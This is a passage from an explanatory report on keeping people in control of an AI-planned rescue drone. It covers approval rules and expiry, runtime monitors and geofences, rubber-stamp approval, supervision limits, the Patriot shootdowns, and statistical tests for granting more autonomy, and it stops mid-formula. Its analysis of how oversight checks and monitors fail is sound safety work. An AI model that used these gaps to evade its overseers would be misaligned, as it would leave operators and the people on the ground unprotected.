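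The first group blocked 60% of the excessive actions, the second 54% and the third 40%. The rules automatically allowed few of these actions, because people had set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". People personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the third group. When asked about an excessive action, this group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request.

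Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that any request reaching them had already passed a check, but Yan didn't test this. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the third group, so the groups weren't fully randomised. The standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9 without reliably saving time. The rescue service has a better way to keep requests rare, which is to require approval only for irreversible actions.

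### Expiry, changed scenes and lost links

Under the grant, an approval lapses after 30 seconds. Someone walking at one metre per second could cover 30 metres in that time, and the drop only has to be 10 metres from anyone the crew can see, so the drone also has to check for people just before release. The pack takes about two seconds to fall from 20 metres, and the same person could walk only two metres in that time.

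The planner should cancel an approval before it expires and request a new one if another person appears near the drop point, the climber moves, or the predicted landing area shifts by more than a metre or two. If these triggers are too sensitive, every gust will produce a new request and the commander will start approving them by habit. The service should use trial flights to set the triggers, counting how many new requests reflected a real danger.

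If the radio link drops between approval and release, the drone should keep the pack even if the approval is still valid, because the commander may have just seen the companion stand up and tried to cancel. The drone then follows its lost-link procedure and flies home. If the link returns, the planner must request a new approval. In a gully with poor reception, this rule may prevent any drop at all, so the planner should test the link before it proposes a drop point.

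The link can also fail just after release, so the commander gets no confirmation and presses the button again. To avoid dropping a second pack, the drone should give each request its own number and accept an approval for that number only once. The crew should treat the pack as possibly dropped until they have seen the hook or the snow.

A default that is safe on one mission can be harmful on another. Agrawal and colleagues describe a search for a sailor overboard, an example that came from discussions with the US Navy. If a drone has found the sailor and no other help is near, it should land on the water and serve as a beacon when its battery runs low, rather than fly home.

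### Fixed limits outside the AI

Some dangers are simple enough for separate software to block, even if the planner proposes the action and the commander approves it. For example, the software can enforce a geofence, a boundary that keeps an aircraft inside or outside an area. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a layer of fixed rules that checks every proposed action against human authorisation, geofences and safety policies. The article is promotional and reports no test results.

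Runtime assurance is the established method for flight. A monitor checks the aircraft and the commands from its main controller, and a simpler backup controller changes or replaces any command that would break a limit. The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can verify the monitor without verifying the AI. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn in 2016. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up.

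The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it is no longer safe. For a drone flying straight at a geofence at speed *v*, with a reaction delay *t* and maximum braking *b*, the distance left must be at least

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*).

A drone flying at 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 3 metres per second squared, needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres to stop. If it carries a heavier pack and brakes more weakly than the monitor assumes, it will cross the boundary.

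Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a system on a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights. As the jet neared a limit, the system gradually mixed the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre. It enforced the altitude limits and the geofence even when the pilot tried to break them. The force on the pilot briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the model. Singletary and colleagues say the safety guarantees depend on the model.

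Fixed limits work best when they rely on something simple to measure. The geofence needs only a position and a map. The minimum distance from people is much less independent of the planner, because the software has to locate the people first. If it uses the same detector as the planner, it will miss the same people. A colour camera or the payload operator's own search provides a better check.

The same caution applies when another AI model does the checking. Yan built a classifier that sorts software tools by what they can do, so that a user's rules could block certain categories. In a test, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category, and Yan concluded that it wasn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

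Limits of this kind cannot establish whether the climber is conscious, whether she needs the pack, or whether rescuers will reach her in two minutes. Someone also has to verify the monitor, as Hobbs and colleagues note, and a faulty monitor can itself cause a failure. They advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would be enough. For the pack, the backup is simple, since the drone only has to keep the hook closed.

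### Detecting automatic approval

A commander's approval rate is informative only if the service knows how many requests deserved refusal. Suppose the planner makes 100 requests and one is faulty. A commander who reads them all and refuses the faulty one approves 99%. So does a commander who reads nothing and refuses one at random, almost certainly the wrong one. If ten of the 100 requests were faulty, a 99% approval rate would mean that the commander had approved at least nine of the faulty ones.

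Decision times help to identify approvals given without proper checks. If an experienced commander needs at least six seconds to look at the landing area, the people and the wind, an approval after one second wasn't based on all three. A long decision time is weaker evidence of careful checking, since the commander may have been talking on the radio. Comparing easy and difficult requests is more useful, because an attentive commander will usually take longer over a drop near a companion than over one on an empty slope.

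The best long-term record of this problem comes from software. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because code waited longer in a queue, so a manager looking only at elapsed time could have mistaken the delay for greater care.

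Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust, but they accept that the agents' code may have improved. They had no direct measure of the code's quality, and reviewers would also comment less on better code, so the fall in comments doesn't settle the question.

The service can get the missing measure by planting faults in release requests, as it already does to test how commanders handle search proposals. On training flights, the instructor sets the drone so that it can't release a pack on a faulty request, even if the commander approves. The faults should be ones the fixed limits would miss, such as a ground team about to walk through the landing area or an unmarked companion visible only in the colour image. The instructor also counts how many good requests the commander refuses.

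The number of planted faults has to be reasonably large. A commander who catches all 20 planted faults could still be missing up to 14% of such faults in the long run, at 95% confidence. Catching all 60 out of 60 would lower that figure to about 5%. A small service will need several seasons or shared exercises to reach 60.

Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and inspecting long runs of approvals a second time. A long run justifies checking the log, but it doesn't prove carelessness. If 1% of requests are faulty, a commander who judges every request correctly still has about a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row.

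## From approval to supervision

Requiring approval for every drop limits how fast a crew can work. When an avalanche has caught several people, or when the service owns more than one drone, someone will propose that the software release a pack unless the commander objects. The commander would then supervise drops instead of authorising them. The table shows how this arrangement relates to the three stages and the loop terms.

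| Arrangement | Who performs the drop | If the commander does nothing | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception stage | The crew | The pack stays on the drone | None needed, because a person acts |
| Decision-support stage | The crew, with advice from software | The pack stays on the drone | None needed, because a person acts |
| Human-authorised action | Software, once the commander approves | The pack stays on the drone | Human in the loop |
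| Supervised action | Software, unless the commander objects in time | The pack falls | Human on the loop |
| Action with no chance to intervene | Software | The pack falls | Human out of the loop |

Under supervision, a drop goes ahead if the commander is too busy on the radio to stop it. A broken link would also leave the commander unable to stop it, even though nobody had decided to remove that control. A grant for supervised drops would therefore have to require a working link at the moment of release.

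The table can mislead when software has already made part of the decision. Suppose a drone carrying one pack finds three avalanche survivors. The planning software ranks them and prompts the commander to approve a drop to the first person on the list. The commander is in the loop for the drop because they approve every release, but the software has selected who gets the pack. If the screen doesn't show the other two survivors, the commander can't know that there was a choice.

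Abraham and colleagues describe a similar filter in their plans for rescue drones. If more drones raise alerts at once than the operator can handle, the system ranks the alerts, and the drones still waiting act on the software's assessment until the operator reaches them. That is sensible in an emergency, but nobody supervises those drones while they wait. The rescue service should list ranking and filtering as separate functions, each with its own grant of authority, and the screen should show how many people or drop points the software has set aside.

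### Being informed and having control

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people increasingly use "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without explaining what the human does. They compare this to greenwashing, in which a company makes a product sound better for the environment than it is.

They trace part of the problem to two meanings of "loop". Someone whose colleagues keep them in the loop receives information but doesn't normally have to act on it. In a control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back to the machinery. A person can therefore be in the loop in the everyday sense but have no control. For example, a rescue manager who watches a drone's search on a live map is well informed, but can't change the search without a way to send the drone instructions.

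The law can give organisations a reason to be vague about human involvement. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation may gain from having a person nominally involved. They also cite Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

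The paper presents an argument but no count of how often organisations do this. It mainly addresses systems that make decisions about people, where the outcome doesn't normally flow back to the sources of the data. Wilson and colleagues accept that robots can have a real control loop with a person in it. The rescue drone has one for the drop, since the hook stays closed if the commander refuses.

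Their questions are more useful than a ban on the phrase: who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. For supervised drops, the answers to the last two depend largely on how much time the supervisor has.

### When a veto is real

A supervisor has a real veto only if

time available ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit.

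Suppose the drone announces a drop and releases the pack 20 seconds later unless the commander stops it. A companion is sitting too close to the drop point when the countdown begins. The imaginary service has timed its commanders in exercises:

| Step | Commander watching the screen | Commander talking on the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the announcement | 2 s | 12 s |
| Understand the danger | 4 s | 4 s |
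| Decide to stop the drop | 4 s | 4 s |
| Send the command to the drone | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 11 s | 21 s |

A commander who is paying attention can press the button with nine seconds to spare, but one who is on the radio presses it a second too late, after the pack has left the hook.

The commander's time to intervene starts when the danger becomes visible, which may be well after the countdown begins. If the drop point is clear at first and the companion walks towards it eight seconds before release, even the attentive commander is three seconds too slow. Extending the countdown to a minute wouldn't help, because the companion could still move in the last eight seconds. The drone itself would have to hold the pack when someone approaches, as it does when an approval is pending.

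The service should also allow for slow responses, since a countdown based on the average response time would leave many commanders too little time. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) asked 33 people to watch simulated missions of a ground vehicle with a drone flying ahead of it. When the vehicle stopped and requested help, participants took 3.57 seconds on average to decide whether to take over. The standard deviation was 3.06 seconds, so some took far longer. They were already watching the screen, and the vehicle was standing still. A commander with other work to do would probably be slower.

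A test car operated by Uber killed a woman in 2018. According to Abraham and colleagues, its software detected her six seconds before the crash but recognised the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before it. The car wasn't designed to alert the driver, and few people could have understood an alert and braked in 1.3 seconds. The driver could still watch the road, but the software didn't help them decide when to intervene.

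Supervision may also make people feel less responsible for the mission. In the Chalmers experiment, participants rated their responsibility at 3.85 out of 7 when the vehicle prompted them for decisions, and at 2.94 when it made every decision itself. They reported about the same mental workload in both cases. They also rated the fully autonomous version as more reliable, although both versions met the same kinds of situation. The autonomous version allowed no intervention, so it wasn't quite supervision, but the results give reason to doubt that having fewer decisions to make will ease a commander's work or make the commander more watchful.

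### How many drones one person can handle

The main attraction of supervision is that one person may be able to look after several drones. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, studied how many robots a person can operate at once, a number they call fan-out. The usual formula is

number of drones = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a drone can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to that level. If each drone can search alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can supervise 4/1 + 1 = 5 drones. While the first drone searches alone, the operator has time to attend to the other four for a minute each.

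Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list the conditions the formula requires. Requests must arrive one at a time and get an immediate answer, and the operator must never be idle while a drone needs help and must always turn to the right drone. The formula also treats the drones as identical and independent, so it doesn't cover a team in which one drone searches while another carries the pack.

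In practice, drones have to wait for the operator. Two may need help at once, or the operator may need time to remember what a drone was doing or may not realise that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to interaction time. If each drone waits one minute on average, the operator can handle 4/(1 + 1) + 1 = 3 drones instead of 5.

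Cummings and Mitchell tested the difference with people supervising four simulated military drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. Capacity still fell by 36% when the software acted unless the operator intervened. A 67% reduction would cut the rescue operator's five drones to one, and a 36% reduction would cut them to three. The percentages come from a single simulation, but they suggest that putting a person on the loop doesn't remove the delays.

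A calculation based on the operator's workload also gives a limit of three drones. If each drone needs the operator for one minute in every five, it takes up 20% of the operator's time, and five drones keep the operator busy the whole time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones stay below that level, at 60%, but a fourth raises the workload to 80%.

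Even the lower number is an upper limit, because the formula doesn't cover every kind of failure. A drone that has missed a climber raises no alert, so a poor detector can seem to have a long neglect time. A nervous operator who checks each drone every two minutes, when it could safely fly alone for four, can handle only 2/1 + 1 = 3 drones even without any waiting. Waiting time also grows with the number of drones, so the service can't assume that a measurement made with two drones will hold for five.

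Recent trials and operations show a wide range of numbers:

| Work | Drones or robots per person | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery over Dallas | Up to 10 | The pilot monitors the flights and intervenes when necessary |
| Simple reconnaissance requests | 1 to 5 | Software plans the mission and checks possible incidents |
| American military swarm trials | 100 | Workload repeatedly passed the overload threshold |

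The delivery figure comes from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review profile of a pilot at the company Flytrex. The pilot doesn't normally fly the drones, but once brought one back when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. By the simple formula, ten drones require nine minutes of neglect for every minute of interaction. That seems plausible for very similar delivery flights within a three-mile radius. A mountain search needs much more judgement, so the service shouldn't copy the number.

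*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) is designed to reduce interaction time. The operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire, and an AI agent writes a program that controls the drones. Each drone has its own agent to verify possible incidents, and the operator receives the incidents' locations with supporting pictures. The researchers compared missions with one to five drones and derived a rule that predicts how long a mission will take. The rule helps an operator decide how many drones to send, although a quick mission can still miss a burning house.

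The largest number of robots per supervisor comes from field studies by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. *GURU* (2026) reports that one person could supervise 100 robots of different types, but that the measured workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. The trials show that one person can direct a group that large, at least for a time, but not that the person could check each robot's decisions. At one second per robot, looking at all of them once would take 100 seconds. Civil crews in the United States also need a waiver before one person may fly more than one small drone at a time.

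### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes in terms of the operator's role in the control loop. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fired only if an operator authorised it, while in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led an assessment of the human errors after the shootdowns.

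The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry. The software classified the descending aircraft as an enemy missile heading for the battery, partly because its criteria were very broad and not limited to the threats expected from Iraq. The Tornado also failed to identify itself as friendly, most likely because its identification equipment had lost power. The battery's crew fired after having about one minute to decide.

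A minute was long enough to notice the symbol on the screen and decide, so judged by time alone, the crew seems to have had a real veto. But it had little information it could use to question the software. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to contact headquarters through another battery's radio and couldn't see the full picture of the airspace. Its training had also taught it to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

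The American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the aircraft's faulty equipment and its route, so automation was only part of the cause.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders tried to add a safeguard. Hawley explains that they kept the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could remain in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer only wanted to prepare, but didn't know or didn't remember that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. When a launcher became ready, the system fired and shot down a US Navy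 F/A-18.

The official summary gives a different account of the launch. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley attributes the safeguard's failure to an order that the officer meant as "prepare" but the machine executed as "fire". In the official account, people did intend to fire, and they approved the launch because they treated reports that influenced one another as independent evidence.

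The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot had nine enemy missile engagements while the coalition flew about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Real targets were so rare that false alarms were a serious danger even if the software rarely misidentified an aircraft. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

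The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, because Patriot engaged all nine missiles and none of them caused damage or casualties. It recommended more operator involvement and control, and changes to the software, displays and training to support this greater role.

Hawley is less hopeful about supervision. An Army general had asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at such monitoring, and that a highly automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. But he accepts that some situations need supervised automation, such as an attack by many missiles at once. When the Air Force began to require its own authorisation for every Patriot shot, the process was often too slow for ballistic missiles, and he thinks this took Patriot out of the fight.

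A misplaced rescue pack is much less dangerous, but a rescue crew could make similar mistakes. If the payload operator agrees with the planner after seeing its recommendation, the commander shouldn't count that as a second opinion.

### Actions that need no approval

The rescue drone already does some things without human approval. It evades a helicopter when a collision is seconds away, and it flies home if it loses the radio link. A manager might argue that a drone trusted to do these things can also be trusted to drop a pack unless someone objects.

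The comparison fails because in those cases the drone has no time to wait for approval. It also has only a few possible responses, so the crew can predict what it will do and the service can test those responses repeatedly. Cummings and Mitchell similarly say that high automation often suits tasks that need no flexible decisions and are unlikely to fail. A drop involves a different slope and different people each time, and the drone can usually wait for approval.

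A high level of autonomy doesn't make a function risky. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) places both avoiding other aircraft and carrying out contingency plans at the higher levels of the framework it uses for drone deliveries. A return on lost link may therefore rank above an approved drop, although the return is much easier to predict.

Automatic responses can also leave people more time to think. Textron's Aerosonde drone reduces its electrical load and heads back to base if the engine fails, according to a company manager Marchbank interviewed. The operator sees an error signal and knows that the drone has already started the first emergency steps.

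Such a function still has to be triggered correctly. In August 2021, the control workstation for an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, locked up 14 hours into a flight. The aircraft had a programmed procedure for returning to base, but the pilot didn't cut the ground link. The aircraft arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed. According to Marchbank's summary, the Air Force investigation found that the aircraft would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link.

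The rescue service had tested its drone with 50 deliberate link failures, but those tests did not cover a workstation that freezes while the link still works. The ground station could send a regular signal that stops when its screen or controls stop working, and the drone could treat the missing signal as a lost link. The service would have to test that too, since a false trigger could send the drone home mid-search.

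### Switching modes in flight

Abraham and colleagues proposed a system for unfamiliar conditions that would switch from supervision to approval during a flight. In their example, a drone finds a possible victim with a confidence score of only 0.43, partly because its training images included few snowy scenes. It asks the operator to confirm the sighting, reject it or request more pictures, instead of starting to follow the person by itself.

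They limit the idea to tasks in which people have time to respond. They also propose a buffer, so that brief changes in image quality don't keep switching the mode. On the rescue drone, the software might require approval when estimated reliability fell below 60%, and return to supervision only when it rose above 75%. The service would need test flights to choose those numbers.

The change would often come at the worst time for the operator. Suppose one person is supervising five drones, each with a neglect time of four minutes and an interaction time of one minute. Fog then enters the valley and cuts each drone's neglect time to one minute. Even if no drone has to wait for attention, the operator can handle only 1/1 + 1 = 2 of them. The other three would have to hover, land or fly home. The service should therefore launch only as many drones as its crew can handle in the more demanding mode,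 or have a tested plan for withdrawing the rest.

An operator also needs time to take over a drone, because they have to work out where it is, what it was doing and what has gone wrong. Nehme and Cummings call this a switching cost, which can vary with the drones and tasks. Alan Hobbs, a human-factors researcher whom Marchbank interviewed, warns that a sudden emergency can startle people after a long quiet period. A commander who has watched uneventful flights for three hours may need much longer to respond than one who has just finished an exercise.

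Handing control of a drone to another person adds the risk that the two will have different ideas of its state. Hobbs notes that a remote pilot may hand over in flight to someone on another continent and then go home, so the new pilot can't easily ask them questions. He suggests preventing interruptions in the control station during transfers, as airline crews do during critical parts of a flight. Moving work to a colleague can relieve an overloaded operator, but the transfer briefly makes both people busier.

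The drone should keep its pack while the mode or commander is changing. Before taking over, the new commander should read back the current mode, any pending drop and what the drone will do if nobody responds. The screen should show the mode beside the release controls, and no command should mean "prepare" in one mode and "release" in another.

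## Deciding whether the evidence justifies the next stage

Before the rescue service let software release packs, it made 60 trial drops over snow. A system that misplaces one pack in 25 would still have about a 9% chance of landing all 60 safely. If all 60 did land safely, the trial would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 5%. Whether that is good enough depends on what the service wanted to establish, which it should have written down before the first drop.

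### Writing the criterion first

An advancement criterion has to come before the trial because people who have seen the results can easily adjust the test to fit them. They may decide that a pack which slid downhill didn't really count, or that the windy flights were unfair. Suppose the software only suggests drop points, and the payload operator releases each pack by hand. The criterion for letting the software release packs after approval might read:

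- **Failure:** a pack lands within 5 metres of anyone, lands more than 10 metres from the approved point, or leaves the hook without a valid approval.
- **Tolerable rate:** below 1% of drops.
- **Confidence:** 95%.
- **Conditions:** snow, wind up to 8 metres per second, with at least a quarter of the drops at night and a quarter in wind above 5 metres per second.
- **Length:** 299 drops with one software version, none of which may fail. Every drop counts once the trial begins.
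- **Decision:** the safety officer of a neighbouring rescue service checks the records and reports whether the software passed.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for an Amazon delivery drone are an example of such strictness. The FAA, which regulates American aviation, defined which failures counted, required the company to report every flight once testing began, and refused to accept any percentage of failures.

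The log should also record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a self-driving car's next move is safe. They found that a log which counts failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can make the software look safer than it is, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

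The tolerable failure rate should depend on how much harm a failure does and how well the crew manages without the software. A rate below 1% would be a clear improvement if crews misplace 2% of the packs they release by hand, but it could be worse than manual release if they misplace only 0.2%.

Someone outside the project judges the result, because almost everyone involved has something to gain from a pass. The supplier wants a sale, the project manager wants a success, and the head of operations may have promised the new system to the board. The head of operations is still accountable for approving the next stage and can hold the system back even if it passes, but can't advance it if it fails.

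### How many failure-free flights are enough

If the software fails on a share *p* of flights, and each flight is independent of the others, the chance that one flight goes well is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* flights in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The service wants that chance to be no more than α, the risk it will accept of passing software that fails at rate *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to α and taking logarithms gives

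*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a 1% failure rate and 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and *n* is 298.1, so the service needs 299 flights.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free flights needed | Time at 200 flights a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4 months |
| 2% | 149 | 9 months |
| 1% | 299 | 1.5 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 years |

Here 95% confidence means that software with a failure rate of 1% or worse would pass at most one trial in 20. The probability that software which has passed is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the software was to be good enough before the trial.

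The service could allow one failure, provided it chose that rule beforehand. The chance of at most one failure in *n* flights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% at 473 flights when *p* is 1%. Allowing one failure therefore adds almost a year.

A test that allows no failures also rejects a lot of good software. Software that fails on 0.5% of flights, half the tolerable rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. Even with a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 74%.

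These times also depend on every flight testing the function. If only 30 of the service's 200 flights a year involve a drop, 299 drops will take ten years.

### Checking before the end

A manager who has to wait 18 months for a result will be tempted to check the figures after every flight and advance as soon as they look good enough. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1%, so the software ought to fail. The manager would advance it at flight 299 if there had been no failures. Otherwise the trial would continue, and the manager would advance it at flight 473 if there had been only one failure, at 628 if there had been two, and so on. Any one of these tests, chosen in advance, has a 5% chance of passing the software wrongly. Used one after another, they have a much higher chance:

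| Flight | Failures allowed | Chance of having wrongly advanced by then |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

Each time the manager checks the results, the software gets another chance to pass by luck. Restarting the trial after each failure has a similar effect. Software with a 1% failure rate has about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five separate 299-flight trials.

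A service that wants to check the evidence after every flight needs a test designed for repeated checks, such as the one the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. Wald's test compares two failure rates, one the service would be happy with and one it would not accept. Suppose these rates are 0.5% and 2%, and the service accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction.

After each flight, the service divides the probability of the result at the bad failure rate (2%) by its probability at the good rate (0.5%), and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running score. A failure is four times as likely at the bad rate, so it adds ln(4), or 1.386. A failure-free flight is slightly less likely at the bad rate, so it adds ln(0.98/0.995), or −0.01519. The service advances the software when the score falls to −ln(0.95/0.05), or −2.944, and rejects it when the score rises to +2.944.

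Without any failures, this takes 2.944/0.01519 = 193.8 flights, so the service can advance after flight 194. Each failure adds about 92 flights to the trial, because it takes about 91 successful flights to offset the failed one.

| Failures so far | Advance at flight | Reject if the latest failure comes by flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | – |
| 1 | 287 | – |
| 2 | 379 | – |
| 3 | 471 | 82 |
| 4 | 563 | 175 |

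The trial lasts about 320 flights on average if the true failure rate is 0.5%, and about 210 if it is 2%. A fixed-length trial with the same error risks would need more than 500. However, Wald's test only compares the two rates, which is easier than showing that the true rate is no higher than 0.5%. A run of 194 flights without a failure is strong evidence for 0.5% over 2%, but by the earlier formula it only supports a failure rate below about 1.5%.

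### Where drone trials break the assumptions

Both tests treat flights as independent, but the service may fly ten times in one day with the same crew, weather and snow. If each day's ten flights always succeeded or failed together, 299 flights would amount to about 30 separate trials and would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 9.5%. Real flights fall between that extreme and full independence.

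Long runs of success can be especially misleading. Salako and Muhammad compared a model in which outcomes were independent with one in which each outcome could depend on the one before. In the second model, confidence rose at first as failure-free results accumulated, but eventually fell towards zero. Steady, easy conditions can produce a long run of successes even when the overall failure rate is too high. A calm winter could do the same in a drone trial, so the service should spread its flights over many days, crews and valleys.

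The formulas also assume that the software stays the same. If the supplier updates it every four months, each version gets about 67 flights, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 4.4%. Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their results to periods between significant updates or changes in the environment.

Finally, the trial flights have to resemble the missions. If one flight in five is over sun-warmed rock, 299 flights include about 60 over rock. If there are no failures in those 60, they support a failure rate below about 5% over rock, whatever the overall figure. The service could improve that estimate with more trial flights over rock.

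### What operation alone can't prove

This kind of evidence is much more limited for rare disasters. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers systems that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

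Butler and Finelli also rejected trying to get around the problem by fixing each fault as it appears and extending the trend of falling failure rates. Using data from an earlier experiment, they calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers take over from self-driving cars. A rescue service shouldn't move its planner to the next stage just because commanders overrule it less each month, since the decline could also be a sign of automation bias.

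The other shortcut is to combine several imperfect safeguards and multiply their failure rates. If the planner chooses a bad drop point once in 100 drops and the limit check misses one bad point in 20, multiplying gives one bad drop in 2,000. That figure is correct only if their errors are independent, which is unlikely when both use the same detector. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

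Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Showing that their death rate was 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars.

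By the same formula, 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough to show that the cars crashed no more often than people did. The 100 cars could drive that far in about a month. Operating a system can provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. The rescue service can therefore hope to show that it misplaces fewer than 1% of its packs, but it will never fly enough to show directly that its drone kills someone less than once in a million flights.

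### Simulation and shared data

Simulation can produce huge numbers of trials cheaply. If the planner makes 10,000 simulated drops without a failure, the formula supports a failure rate below 0.03%, but only in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the gusts that come over a ridge, the planner may fail when they occur in real flights.

Developers often simulate selected dangerous situations instead of ordinary journeys. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that such testing has no agreed stopping rule and doesn't by itself show how much risk remains. It may also find faults that hardly matter. In a study of large IBM systems, more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

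Selected situations can still help to estimate a failure rate if the service knows how often each one occurs. Suppose the planner fails on 0.2% of simulated drops in calm air, 1% in gusts and 6% when a companion is close to the casualty. If those situations make up 70%, 25% and 5% of missions, the overall rate is 0.69%. A plain average of the three rates would be 2.4%. Drops with a companion nearby contribute most to both figures, so the service can concentrate its real trial drops there and use them to check the simulator's predictions against where packs land.

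By pooling their data, ten services that each fly 200 times a year could record 2,995 real flights in 18 months, which would take one service alone 15 years. They would need the same software, the same definition of failure and an agreement to report every flight. Even then, a low average failure rate could hide a high rate at one service with steep gullies. The pooled record is therefore best for finding faults in the shared software and hardware, and each service still needs local flights to test the system with its own crew and terrain.

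### Counting what was known before the trial

The failure-free formula leaves out everything the service knew before the first flight. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating those probabilities as results arrive. The starting probabilities are hard to justify, and they strongly affect the answer when there are few or no failures.

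The conservative method that Zhao and colleagues developed in 2020 asks for much less. The assessor states only how confident they are, before the trial, that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target. The method then uses whichever set of starting probabilities fits that statement and gives the least favourable result. For a failure-free trial, the worst case is that the rate is either exactly at the target or only just too high to accept. If θ is the confidence beforehand, *e* the target and *p* the highest tolerable rate, the confidence after *n* good flights is at least

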